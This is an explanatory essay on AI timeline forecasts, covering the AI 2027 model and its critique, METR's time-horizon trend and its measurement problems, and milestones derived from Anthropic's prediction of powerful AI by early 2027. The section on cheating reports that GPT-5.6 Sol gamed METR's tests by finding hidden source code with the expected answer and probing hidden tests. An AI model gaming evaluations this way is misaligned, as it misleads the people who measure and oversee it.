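The corrections would not have changed the scenario either. Lifland told AXRP that he and his colleagues made the timelines forecast fairly late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The forecast mainly explained their reasoning. This makes the bug less important to the story, but it strengthens titotal's complaint that the appendices gave the story more scientific authority than they justified.

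### The rebuilt model

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a replacement model by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner. The first of its three stages ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. As before, the model extends METR's time horizons to a level the forecaster chooses.

In the second stage, AI improves its "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from the results. Automated coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but a company still has limited computing power to run them, so better coding alone helps less and less. This stage ends when an AI has the taste of the best human researcher and can do all AI research without people. In the last stage, AI improves itself, and the outcome depends on whether its taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some runs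 superintelligence follows within months, and in others progress stalls until more computing power becomes available.

The AI Futures Project says its new median for full automation of coding is about three to five years later than the old one, mostly because it changed the research speed-up, the same part of the model that had contained the bug. The group says its modelling improvements changed its views more than anything it had observed in the world since April. A shift of several years in the forecast may therefore mostly reflect changes to the model rather than developments in AI.

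Readers can enter their own numbers on a website. According to the announcement, only some of the default values are based on data, and the rest are guesses. Lifland adjusted the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes, although he expects fewer than last time because the group tested this model more thoroughly.

The model now depends less on the disputed curve. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it combines three methods of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, weighted by each author's confidence in them. One uses coding uplift, a measure of how much AI speeds up programmers' work. The forecasters are much less uncertain about the uplift an automated coder would provide than about the time horizon it would need, and superexponential growth matters much less to the result.

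### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal has no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise. He objects to people presenting them as rigorous research and to readers "basing life decisions on them", which he says he has seen happen with AI 2027. As a physicist, he expects a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a good record against existing data before anyone acts on it. He thinks that even the wide intervals in AI 2027 understate the uncertainty, and he recommends plans that would work out tolerably however AI develops.

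The authors reply that "vibes+modeling" is better than vibes alone. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot upfront and pays off over a career. Applicants who ignore AI are in effect assuming it is far away, while those who avoid every long commitment are assuming it may be close. He generally agrees with titotal about robust plans, but says the advice is hard to follow without probabilities. Two people can both be extremely uncertain about when AGI will arrive, yet they should make very different plans if one thinks it is equally likely in each of the next thousand years and the other gives some weight to the short timelines of people at AI companies.

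This is a good argument for having probabilities, but it doesn't show that this simulation improves them. Suppose a reader in April 2025 intuitively gave a superhuman coder a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If she raised that to 45% because of the published model, she moved away from the answer its authors now get from the same method. In a well-known similar case from economics, politicians used the paper *Growth in a Time of Debt* to argue for austerity in Europe in the 2010s, and it became much less convincing after critics found an error in its spreadsheet.

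titotal could find the AI 2027 bug only because the authors had published their code. The same mistaken belief about research speed could have influenced someone's intuition for years, and nobody can run an intuition backwards to check whether it gives absurd results for 2022. Being able to find such errors is a better long-run defence of modelling than the accuracy of any one forecast, though it does little for people who read the first version and missed the correction.

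The economist Tyler Cowen saw the affair as proof that people who warn of disaster from AI need formal modelling and traditional peer review. thezvi answered that titotal's critique was the peer review and that it had worked. This public process took only about two months to turn up serious faults. But titotal had intended to ignore the forecast and reviewed it only because it became popular, so a model with fewer readers might never have been checked as carefully. He also missed the bug in the publicised graph, which the authors found themselves months later.

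thezvi accepted many of the individual criticisms and would have preferred a simpler model with more uncertainty. But he thought titotal was asking for a standard that no forecast of AI could meet, when people have to make their decisions anyway. He didn't think it was enough for the model to be the least bad one available, because a bad enough model is useless even if it has no rivals. In his judgement this one was good enough to be useful.

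Using many models instead of one would remove some of the disagreement. Another reader of the exchange suggested a wide collection, including some models in which progress slows or stops, with only a small weight on AI 2027. This leaves room for titotal's six stories and still produces the probabilities that Lifland says people need, although somebody has to choose the weights. Even with those probabilities, there may be no plan that works well across different timelines. A person who wants to influence AI policy might join a state government now if AGI is three years away, or spend a decade building expertise if it is thirty years away, and a compromise could work poorly in both cases.

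titotal chose not to publish a forecast of his own. He is confident about a few things, for example that AI will not improve itself explosively through better software alone, but he thinks that turning such beliefs into dates would only encourage overconfidence. His position is consistent, but it means that future events can show how wrong the AI 2027 authors were about the date without showing whether he would have done any better.

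## METR's time horizons: extrapolating a measured trend

One of titotal's six stories simply continues METR's long-run trend, as METR's own researchers had already done. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon and calculated that, if the trend continued, AI could complete month-long software tasks half the time by about mid-2029.

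This forecast relies on far fewer judgements than AI 2027's, but critics raise two objections to it, often without separating them. The first is that METR measured the trend badly. The second is that even a perfectly measured trend in software tasks would not show when general AI will arrive. Better data could answer the first objection and still not show that long software tasks are the right thing to measure.

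### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes people three seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

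METR hired professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks against the clock. It took the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people needed two hours and eight hours, it counts the task as four hours long. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no human times. Each AI then attempted every task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. To these results METR fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time:

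p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is its 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an h of about an hour and a β of about 1, so its predicted chance of success is 80% on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks.

Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

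80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a sixth if β is 0.77. Kwa and colleagues found 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons. Some gap is unavoidable because longer tasks give an AI more chances to go wrong. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the idea that success rates fall exponentially with task length. An AI with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes would then have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, about a third as long.

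METR's gaps are wider than that, partly because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing each task of that length.

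The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons seems to have grown. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its other figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. This tenfold difference puts β at about 0.6. Lifland said he would expect a flatter curve if AI systems were acquiring general skills for long tasks.

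But failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours, and the ratio between them fell to about four. METR also found that a single β shared by every AI predicts results on unseen tasks better than a separate β for each. So the flatter curve is weak evidence for Lifland's theory.

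### Three forecasts from one starting point

To get a growth rate, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The slope depends on which systems METR includes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. With an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for systems released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

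Suppose a forecaster starts from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 320 minutes on the enlarged suite. The forecast horizon d days later is 320 × 2^(d / doubling time) minutes. The table compares the three forecasts with METR's results for later systems.

| Release date | Doubling every 207 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days | METR's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
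| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 7 hours | 8 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 8 hours | 11 hours | 15 hours | at least 16 hours |
| June 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 11 hours | 17 hours | 28 hours | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |
| November 2026 | 18 hours | 37 hours | 93 hours | still to come |

All three forecasts start from the same measurement and use the same kind of curve, yet after one year the highest predicted horizon is five times the lowest. In the three forecasts, the horizon reaches one working month (167 hours) in September 2028, September 2027 and February 2027.

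The results from early 2026 are above all three forecasts. This favours the faster rates, though less strongly than it seems, because the starting point is uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. That uncertainty alone means the middle forecast for November 2026 could be anywhere from about 20 to 84 hours.

METR's original forecast looks slow too. A one-month horizon in mid-2029, with a doubling every 207 days, implies a horizon of about two hours in November 2025. Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, although the 95% interval for that estimate just includes two hours. A METR employee made forecasts for 2026 in mid-January and a month later found those for software engineering "much too conservative", according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

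The 89-day rate has its own weaknesses. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their estimate of the recent trend because it was based on seven systems. The rate also depends on the choice of tasks. With the enlarged suite, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the measured horizons of older systems decreased (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) and those of recent systems increased (by 55% for GPT-5).

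*METR time horizons now 10x/year* expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. So far, later systems have hardly changed the estimates. Dror Poleg's dashboard *Old/New*, which uses METR's results for 26 systems, gives doubling times of 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

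METR may be unable to determine which of the three forecasts for November was right, because all three are above 16 hours and it considers measurements above that length unreliable with its present tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical review from October, describes Mythos Preview, added in May, as the last system on METR's chart.

### How good are the measurements?

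METR's suite of 228 tasks has few long ones. Only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. *How to game the METR plot* also counts just 14 tasks in the original suite that take one to four hours, the range where the leading systems of 2025 had their horizons.

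METR replies that the trend is more reliable than any point on it. If the suite's tasks are too easy, every AI's horizon comes out too long, but the doubling time barely changes. This is a good reply to concerns about errors that affect all systems alike, but not about errors in the longest tasks, which only the newest systems can do. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if researchers consistently misjudge the length of those tasks, they could also misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

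The task lengths are rough estimates, and METR found that 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates. This would inflate the horizons of the best systems.

The people METR timed may also be a weak standard. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon instead as the task length at which an AI's success rate matches people's. By that definition, Opus 4.5's horizon is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, it drops to 35.9 minutes. METR's usual definition is much less sensitive to such assumptions, but it relies on the same timings.

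Until March 2026 METR's calculation also contained a mistake. It included a penalty on steep curves that made all of them slightly too flat. Removing the penalty cut recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. METR then tried other reasonable choices, with large effects on Opus 4.6:

| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
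| One slope shared by all AIs | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

METR tested the private tasks separately because AI companies might have trained on the public ones. Nathan Witkin raised this worry in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* and noted that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. Leaving out public tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10% for most systems, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because of its high scores on a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at that kind of problem, in which case the drop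 shows how sensitive the horizon can be to a few tasks.

These corrections mostly lower the newest horizons, which makes the recent trend less steep, but the trend still points to an earlier date than METR's original one. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon was only 5 hours 20 minutes and horizons have since doubled every 207 days, they would reach one working month around the end of 2028. They would reach it in mid-2029 or later only if growth fell below its long-run rate.

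Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, examined a different assumption behind METR's curve, that every doubling of human time is an equal increase in difficulty for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from the AI results and found that it hardly rises as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did, and much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They do not challenge the exponential growth in time horizons.

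This provides part of what titotal wanted from AI 2027, a measurement of how difficulty changes with task length. Between 30 minutes and 30 hours, doublings do not generally get easier, although Lifland expected most of that effect at horizons of weeks or months. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between difficulty and length could become flatter or steeper for tasks longer than those in METR's current suite, which would undermine any extrapolation from that suite.

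### When the AI cheats

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run with the same tools, which added a problem that better statistics can't solve. On one task it found hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. This interval is so wide because discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 11.3-hour estimate matches the slowest rate in the table of forecasts, and the 71-hour estimate is far above the fastest.

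None of these three numbers measures what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done without cheating. Counting a cheated task as a failure underestimates the model if it would have solved the task anyway, and counting it as a success assumes that it would have. METR considers none of the numbers robust, but it concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors on software and research tasks.

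Longer tasks would remove the ceiling, but they would not stop the cheating and they take a lot of work to make. A reply to the critique *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* says that researchers spent several years of combined work timing people on the existing tasks, and that the timing data still have gaps. It expects the difficulty of making tasks to grow exponentially with their length, and the tasks to become less realistic, because most work that takes people more than 16 hours is not self-contained.

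### What a perfect measurement would leave open

The best-known criticism of the chart is more about its meaning than its precision. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, praises METR's tasks and most of its paper but calls the vertical axis arbitrary. The time people need to count the words in a passage, for example, depends mostly on its length. Marcus and Davis say that GPT-4 could probably score 50% on one reasonable set of tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and on another that take 20 minutes. They also object that METR's social media posts left out the paper's careful caveats, and that people then applied a chart about software to thinking in general.

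This example is a serious problem for forecast dates even if the growth rate is right. Horizons of 30 seconds and 20 minutes differ by a factor of 40, or about 5.3 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, two forecasters who each used one of those collections to predict when AI would reach the same horizon would name dates about three years apart.

METR later found differences of that size between kinds of work. One of the paper's main authors reports, in an account of its limitations published by METR (2026), that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. He still stands by the long-run growth rate for software and research tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, which weakens the suggestion that only software is improving this way.

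A defender of METR, replying to Witkin at Transformer, recalled Marcus predicting that the trend would not extend beyond software, and called that prediction probably wrong. Marcus and Davis had written only that results elsewhere "might be quite different", which is too vague to score. The defender also asked critics to write down exactly how far they expect the trend to generalise. Such a prediction would be more useful than a general warning, and the request applies equally to anyone who uses METR's chart to predict when general AI will arrive.

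Marcus returned to the chart after the Mythos Preview result. In a post on X, he conceded that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was a real advance, but complained that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability. METR can partly answer this objection. In the original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, so the growth is not a result of using the lower threshold.

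METR's measured trend does not cover the high reliability that many jobs need. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. To measure a 99% horizon, METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of the tasks. METR expects a similar trend at high reliability but has no data showing one.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with full instructions and a program can score them, whereas a real project may have unclear goals and depend on other people. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes during the task. AI did worse on the messier tasks, but it improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy ones. In later work, success rates dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying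 on automatic scoring.

People who know a project work much faster than the people METR timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to make some repairs to METR's own code. The AI results fitted the contractors' times. At those ratios, eight hours of contractor work might take a maintainer half an hour to an hour and a half. An AI with an eight-hour horizon is therefore far from able to replace an experienced programmer for a day.

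In *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, Epoch AI asks why so little work has been automated if AI can already do most one-hour tasks. Most emails take less than an hour, yet people still write them. Messy work, missing context and low reliability explain much of this, even if METR's data are correct. A forecaster therefore cannot turn a time horizon into a date for general AI without separately estimating how much these obstacles matter.

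Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because new employees often start to become useful after about that long. But they warned that their forecast was for software tasks, and that a one-month horizon on those tasks doesn't mean an AI outperforms most experts given a month for any task. The meaning of longer horizons is even less clear. An AI with a three-year horizon might do a three-year project with normal supervision from a manager, or do the whole job alone. METR cannot distinguish the two from its data because none of its tasks involve working with a person over several exchanges.

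Sarma and colleagues suggest using time horizons as one of several imperfect indicators. They propose that governments reconsider plans based on long timelines once AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. This is a much more modest use of the trend than predicting when general AI will arrive. But METR's present task suite could not show when AI had become able to complete such projects, because none of its tasks is longer than 30 hours.

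## Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 and the milestones a critic derived from it

Anthropic published no model with its forecast of "powerful AI", so critics had no code or fitted curve to check. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research instead derived a series of dated milestones that people should see during 2026 if the forecast was right. Readers can partly check these against METR's measurements and Anthropic's own reports.

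Anthropic made the forecast in March 2025, when it advised the White House on a national plan for AI. In its submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a public post about the submission, it wrote that it expects such systems "in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this view to Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. But Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Anthropic also made a firmer claim in the submission, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

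Greenblatt tested the stronger wording because no result could disprove a forecast that something "could emerge as soon as" a given date. He reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like the stronger view.

Anthropic defines powerful AI as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use every interface available to a person working at a computer. The system must also be able to work through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, and to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. The company's shorthand for this is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

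### Turning the definition into a test

Greenblatt set out his method in November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had been more precise and had come with intermediate predictions. He inferred from the company's descriptions that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

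- carry out AI research and development (AI R&D) with practically no human help, at least as fast as human staff would;
- do nearly all the remote work in scientific R&D at any one company, in most fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The milestones do not require enough computing power to automate every company or job at once. Greenblatt considers the forecast clearly false if AI is obviously incapable of all three by the start of July 2027, which is a generous reading of "early 2027". The first is the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. A company might keep its best system secret, but he expects strong evidence to become public soon afterwards.

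His rule leaves some outcomes undecided. If AI could do its own research by July 2027 but not most office jobs, the forecast would be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The rule also doesn't test whether AI can control laboratory equipment, which is the fourth part of Anthropic's definition.

Anthropic gave no probability. Greenblatt assumed it meant about 50% and put his own estimate at 6%. If a reader starts by giving the two views equal weight, the arrival of powerful AI on time would raise the weight on Anthropic's view to 89%. A miss would lower it only to 35%, because a forecaster who says 50% expects to be wrong half the time. A miss in 2027 would therefore be fairly weak evidence against Anthropic's general outlook, and it would come too late for anyone who had planned around the date.

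### Ninety per cent of the code

Greenblatt knew of only one earlier prediction that could help. In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it after twelve. Only the first part, which had a deadline of September 2025, was firm enough to test.

Amodei did not make clear whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was wrong by a wide margin. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. It cited industry surveys and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor evidence, although some developers told the outlet much the same.

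The more charitable reading is that Amodei meant code at Anthropic. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but not uniformly. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about half of merged code, meaning code that staff accept into a shared codebase. Counting scripts that people run once and throw away would bring the share closer to 90%. Greenblatt relied partly on private conversations with employees, so outsiders can't check his figure either.

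Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. May 2026 was fourteen months after Amodei's prediction, and "more than 80%" doesn't establish that the share had reached 90%. The Decoder nevertheless put "over 90%" in its headline. In January, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had announced that AI wrote 100% of his code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). His claim covers one engineer, who runs the product he was describing.

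Greenblatt calculated that he had beaten Amodei on this question by a little over one bit, meaning that his view implied a probability for the outcome slightly more than twice as high as Amodei's. But he had not published a probability in advance and was guessing what he would have said. He estimated that a reasonable version of the prediction would come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, or between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's figure for May doesn't show whether that estimate was right either.

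Even an exact share of code written by AI would be a poor measure of how much AI speeds up the work. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers spend 40% of their time writing code. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the writing and takes none of their time, a job takes 64% as long as before, which makes them about 1.6 times as fast. If AI writes every line, they are about 1.7 times as fast. Time spent checking the AI's code would reduce these gains. Engineers may also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, much of which may have little value, so the share could rise without much gain in useful output. Greenblatt also suspected that AI companies push staff to use their own products. He asked Anthropic to predict something more meaningful over the next 3 to 12 months, such as which engineering tasks AI would complete alone or how much faster its engineers would work.

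### Working back from March 2027

Since Anthropic had made no such predictions for 2026, Greenblatt wrote some on its behalf. He assumed that progress would be fairly smooth and that AI would greatly speed up AI research, which he thinks the forecast requires. *AI 2027* already described such a path, so he adjusted its dates.

He placed powerful AI halfway between two of the scenario's later stages, which puts it in September 2027 in the story. Anthropic forecast it about six months earlier, in March. He also judged that AI in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario, at the level the story gives for June 2025. Getting from that level to powerful AI takes 27 months in the story, but Anthropic's forecast left only 17, so every stage had to take roughly 60% as long. For example, the scenario's superhuman coder comes six months before powerful AI. Scaled down, that gap is about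 three and a half months, which puts the coder in December 2026. He filled in the earlier stages by judgement.

| Date | Speed of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | most two-week tasks, and nearly all that take a day or two |
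| September 2026 | about 5 times | most tasks of many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
| December 2026 | not stated | all or virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | not stated | all or virtually all AI R&D |
| March 2027 | not stated | powerful AI |

"Five times" means that AI helps the company as much as if all its research engineers did everything, including meetings, five times as fast. The task lengths are how long a random sample of the company's engineering work takes competent engineers who are new to the project. These tasks are harder for AI than METR's, and Greenblatt guessed that the 50% horizon on them was half as long as on METR's. Doubling the lengths in the table therefore gives rough equivalents on METR's scale of 16 hours in March 2026 and 160 hours, about one working month, in June.

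This schedule requires the horizon to double much faster than the fastest rate METR had estimated, which was once every 89 days. Greenblatt put the internal horizon at about an hour and a half in October 2025. Reaching a working day by March would take about 2.4 doublings, or one every two months. Going from a day to two weeks by June would take another 3.3, or more than one a month.

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to match the March row, with engineers 1.75 times as fast and AI typically doing nearly day-long tasks. The two forecasts therefore differed sharply about events less than a year away, which made the milestones useful as a test. The test is weaker because Anthropic never endorsed the milestones. The company could miss several and reply that it had expected a late breakthrough, or that Greenblatt had spaced the stages wrongly.

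### Why Greenblatt expected slower progress

He argued mainly from METR's trend. If it continued, by the end of 2026 AI would complete METR's 16-hour tasks half the time and its three-hour tasks 80% of the time, which is far short of automating all of a company's engineering.

People who expect faster progress often answer that AI will speed up its own development. Greenblatt agreed that it eventually would, but thought the large gains would come late. He estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, since research also depends on other things, such as computing power. Others expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. Greenblatt replied that almost all of that acceleration would have to happen within the next two doublings to automate engineering by the end of 2026. He also thought a big enough breakthrough was unlikely, because breakthroughs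 of that size in automating software work seem to come about once a decade.

He was more sympathetic to an argument from recent experience. AI could barely do programming tasks on its own a year and a half earlier and was now fairly good at them, so it might master them in another year and a half. Companies had not yet tried hard to train AI for long tasks, and the trend had a short record. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that engineers would be more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

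Even with engineering automated, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 would be less likely than not. AI often takes more than a year to go from beating competent professionals to beating the best ones, and a few persistent gaps in its skills could delay full automation. He thought it reasonably likely that powerful AI would arrive some time after automated engineering, perhaps one to four years later. The 6% is a judgement based on these arguments, which he had raised somewhat out of respect for people with very short timelines, including Amodei.

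### The milestones so far

March 2026 looks roughly on schedule on both measures. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at at least 16 hours, which matches the March row if Greenblatt's conversion is right. He has since said that internal horizons are two or three times shorter than METR's. Dividing 16 hours by three gives a little over five hours, which is less than a full day.

The only evidence on engineering speed comes from Anthropic. In a March poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but it would have to be less than half the reported one to miss the milestone of 1.8. However, the poll asked about output rather than speed, and it covered researchers as well as engineers. A few months earlier, the system card for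 Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the technical report published with the model) gave staff estimates of a 20% to 40% speed-up. Either AI help improved enormously over the winter, or staff estimates are unreliable, or both.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, METR cites its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. It adds that Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Anthropic's other headline figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

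Results against the June milestones were mixed. If staff were right about producing four times the output, that was ahead of the "almost 3 times" in the table. Task lengths were probably behind. The milestone was about 160 hours, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that month were 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts that involved cheating. Anthropic did not claim to have reached that milestone either. It wrote in its June essay that, if the trend held, tasks that take people days could come within reach during 2026 and tasks that take weeks in 2027.

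Anthropic's internal results on open-ended engineering problems are better than that suggests. By May, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended ones, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, it took about two hours to trace a crash affecting tens of thousands of training jobs to an obscure setting, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. But another copy of Claude judged whether the sessions had succeeded. People also chose which problems to give Claude, so the sessions are not the random sample that the milestone calls for.

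No independent measurement can settle the September milestone, because tasks that take many months are far beyond METR's suite. AI was ahead of Greenblatt's timeline on one kind of work. He had expected it to usually complete huge, easily checked projects, such as rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language, by October or November 2026. In the spring he described his own trials for Redwood Research, in which AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two such projects, with one or two hours of initial guidance and occasional reminders. The results had bugs and missing features, and the code was poor. He also mentions a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. He says most AI research is different because checking it takes expensive experiments or good judgement.

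The December milestone and the stages after it also look doubtful because they depend on judgement. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the code for training a small AI. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. In both cases, people chose the problem and how to score it. The supervision result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

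Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement more directly by asking several models for the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how the two compare in general. The company also reports that large gaps remain in choosing goals. Its timeline of AI development gives the date "20XX?" for the stage at which AI agents can build and train models themselves.

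Nearly all the evidence on speed and automation comes from a company with a commercial interest in the answer. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says evidence about the automation of AI R&D depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that would be more informative than benchmarks, such as capital's share of research spending. A lab that relies more on AI should spend proportionally more on computing and less on staff. Regular figures of that kind could have tested the September milestone without relying on engineers' own impressions of their productivity.

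### The critic's own forecasts

By the same evidence, Greenblatt was too cautious about 2026. He had projected 16 hours for December, and METR's result for Mythos Preview reached that about eight months early. At the 80% level, however, Opus 4.6 had managed only about 1 hour 10 minutes in February, against his projection of three hours. He also expected benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix real bugs, to take another year or more to saturate, but Anthropic described SWE-bench as saturated seven months later. His forecast of a 1.75-fold speed-up by December also looks low, unless Anthropic's staff overestimated their own speed-up by more than a factor of two.

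He acknowledged much of this in his spring post. He had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, and now expected it to be a good deal faster. He had thought AI's 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now put the ratio at around 20, possibly well over 100. Growth on those tasks had also become faster than exponential somewhat earlier than he had expected. His probability that AI R&D would be fully automated by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to just under 30%.

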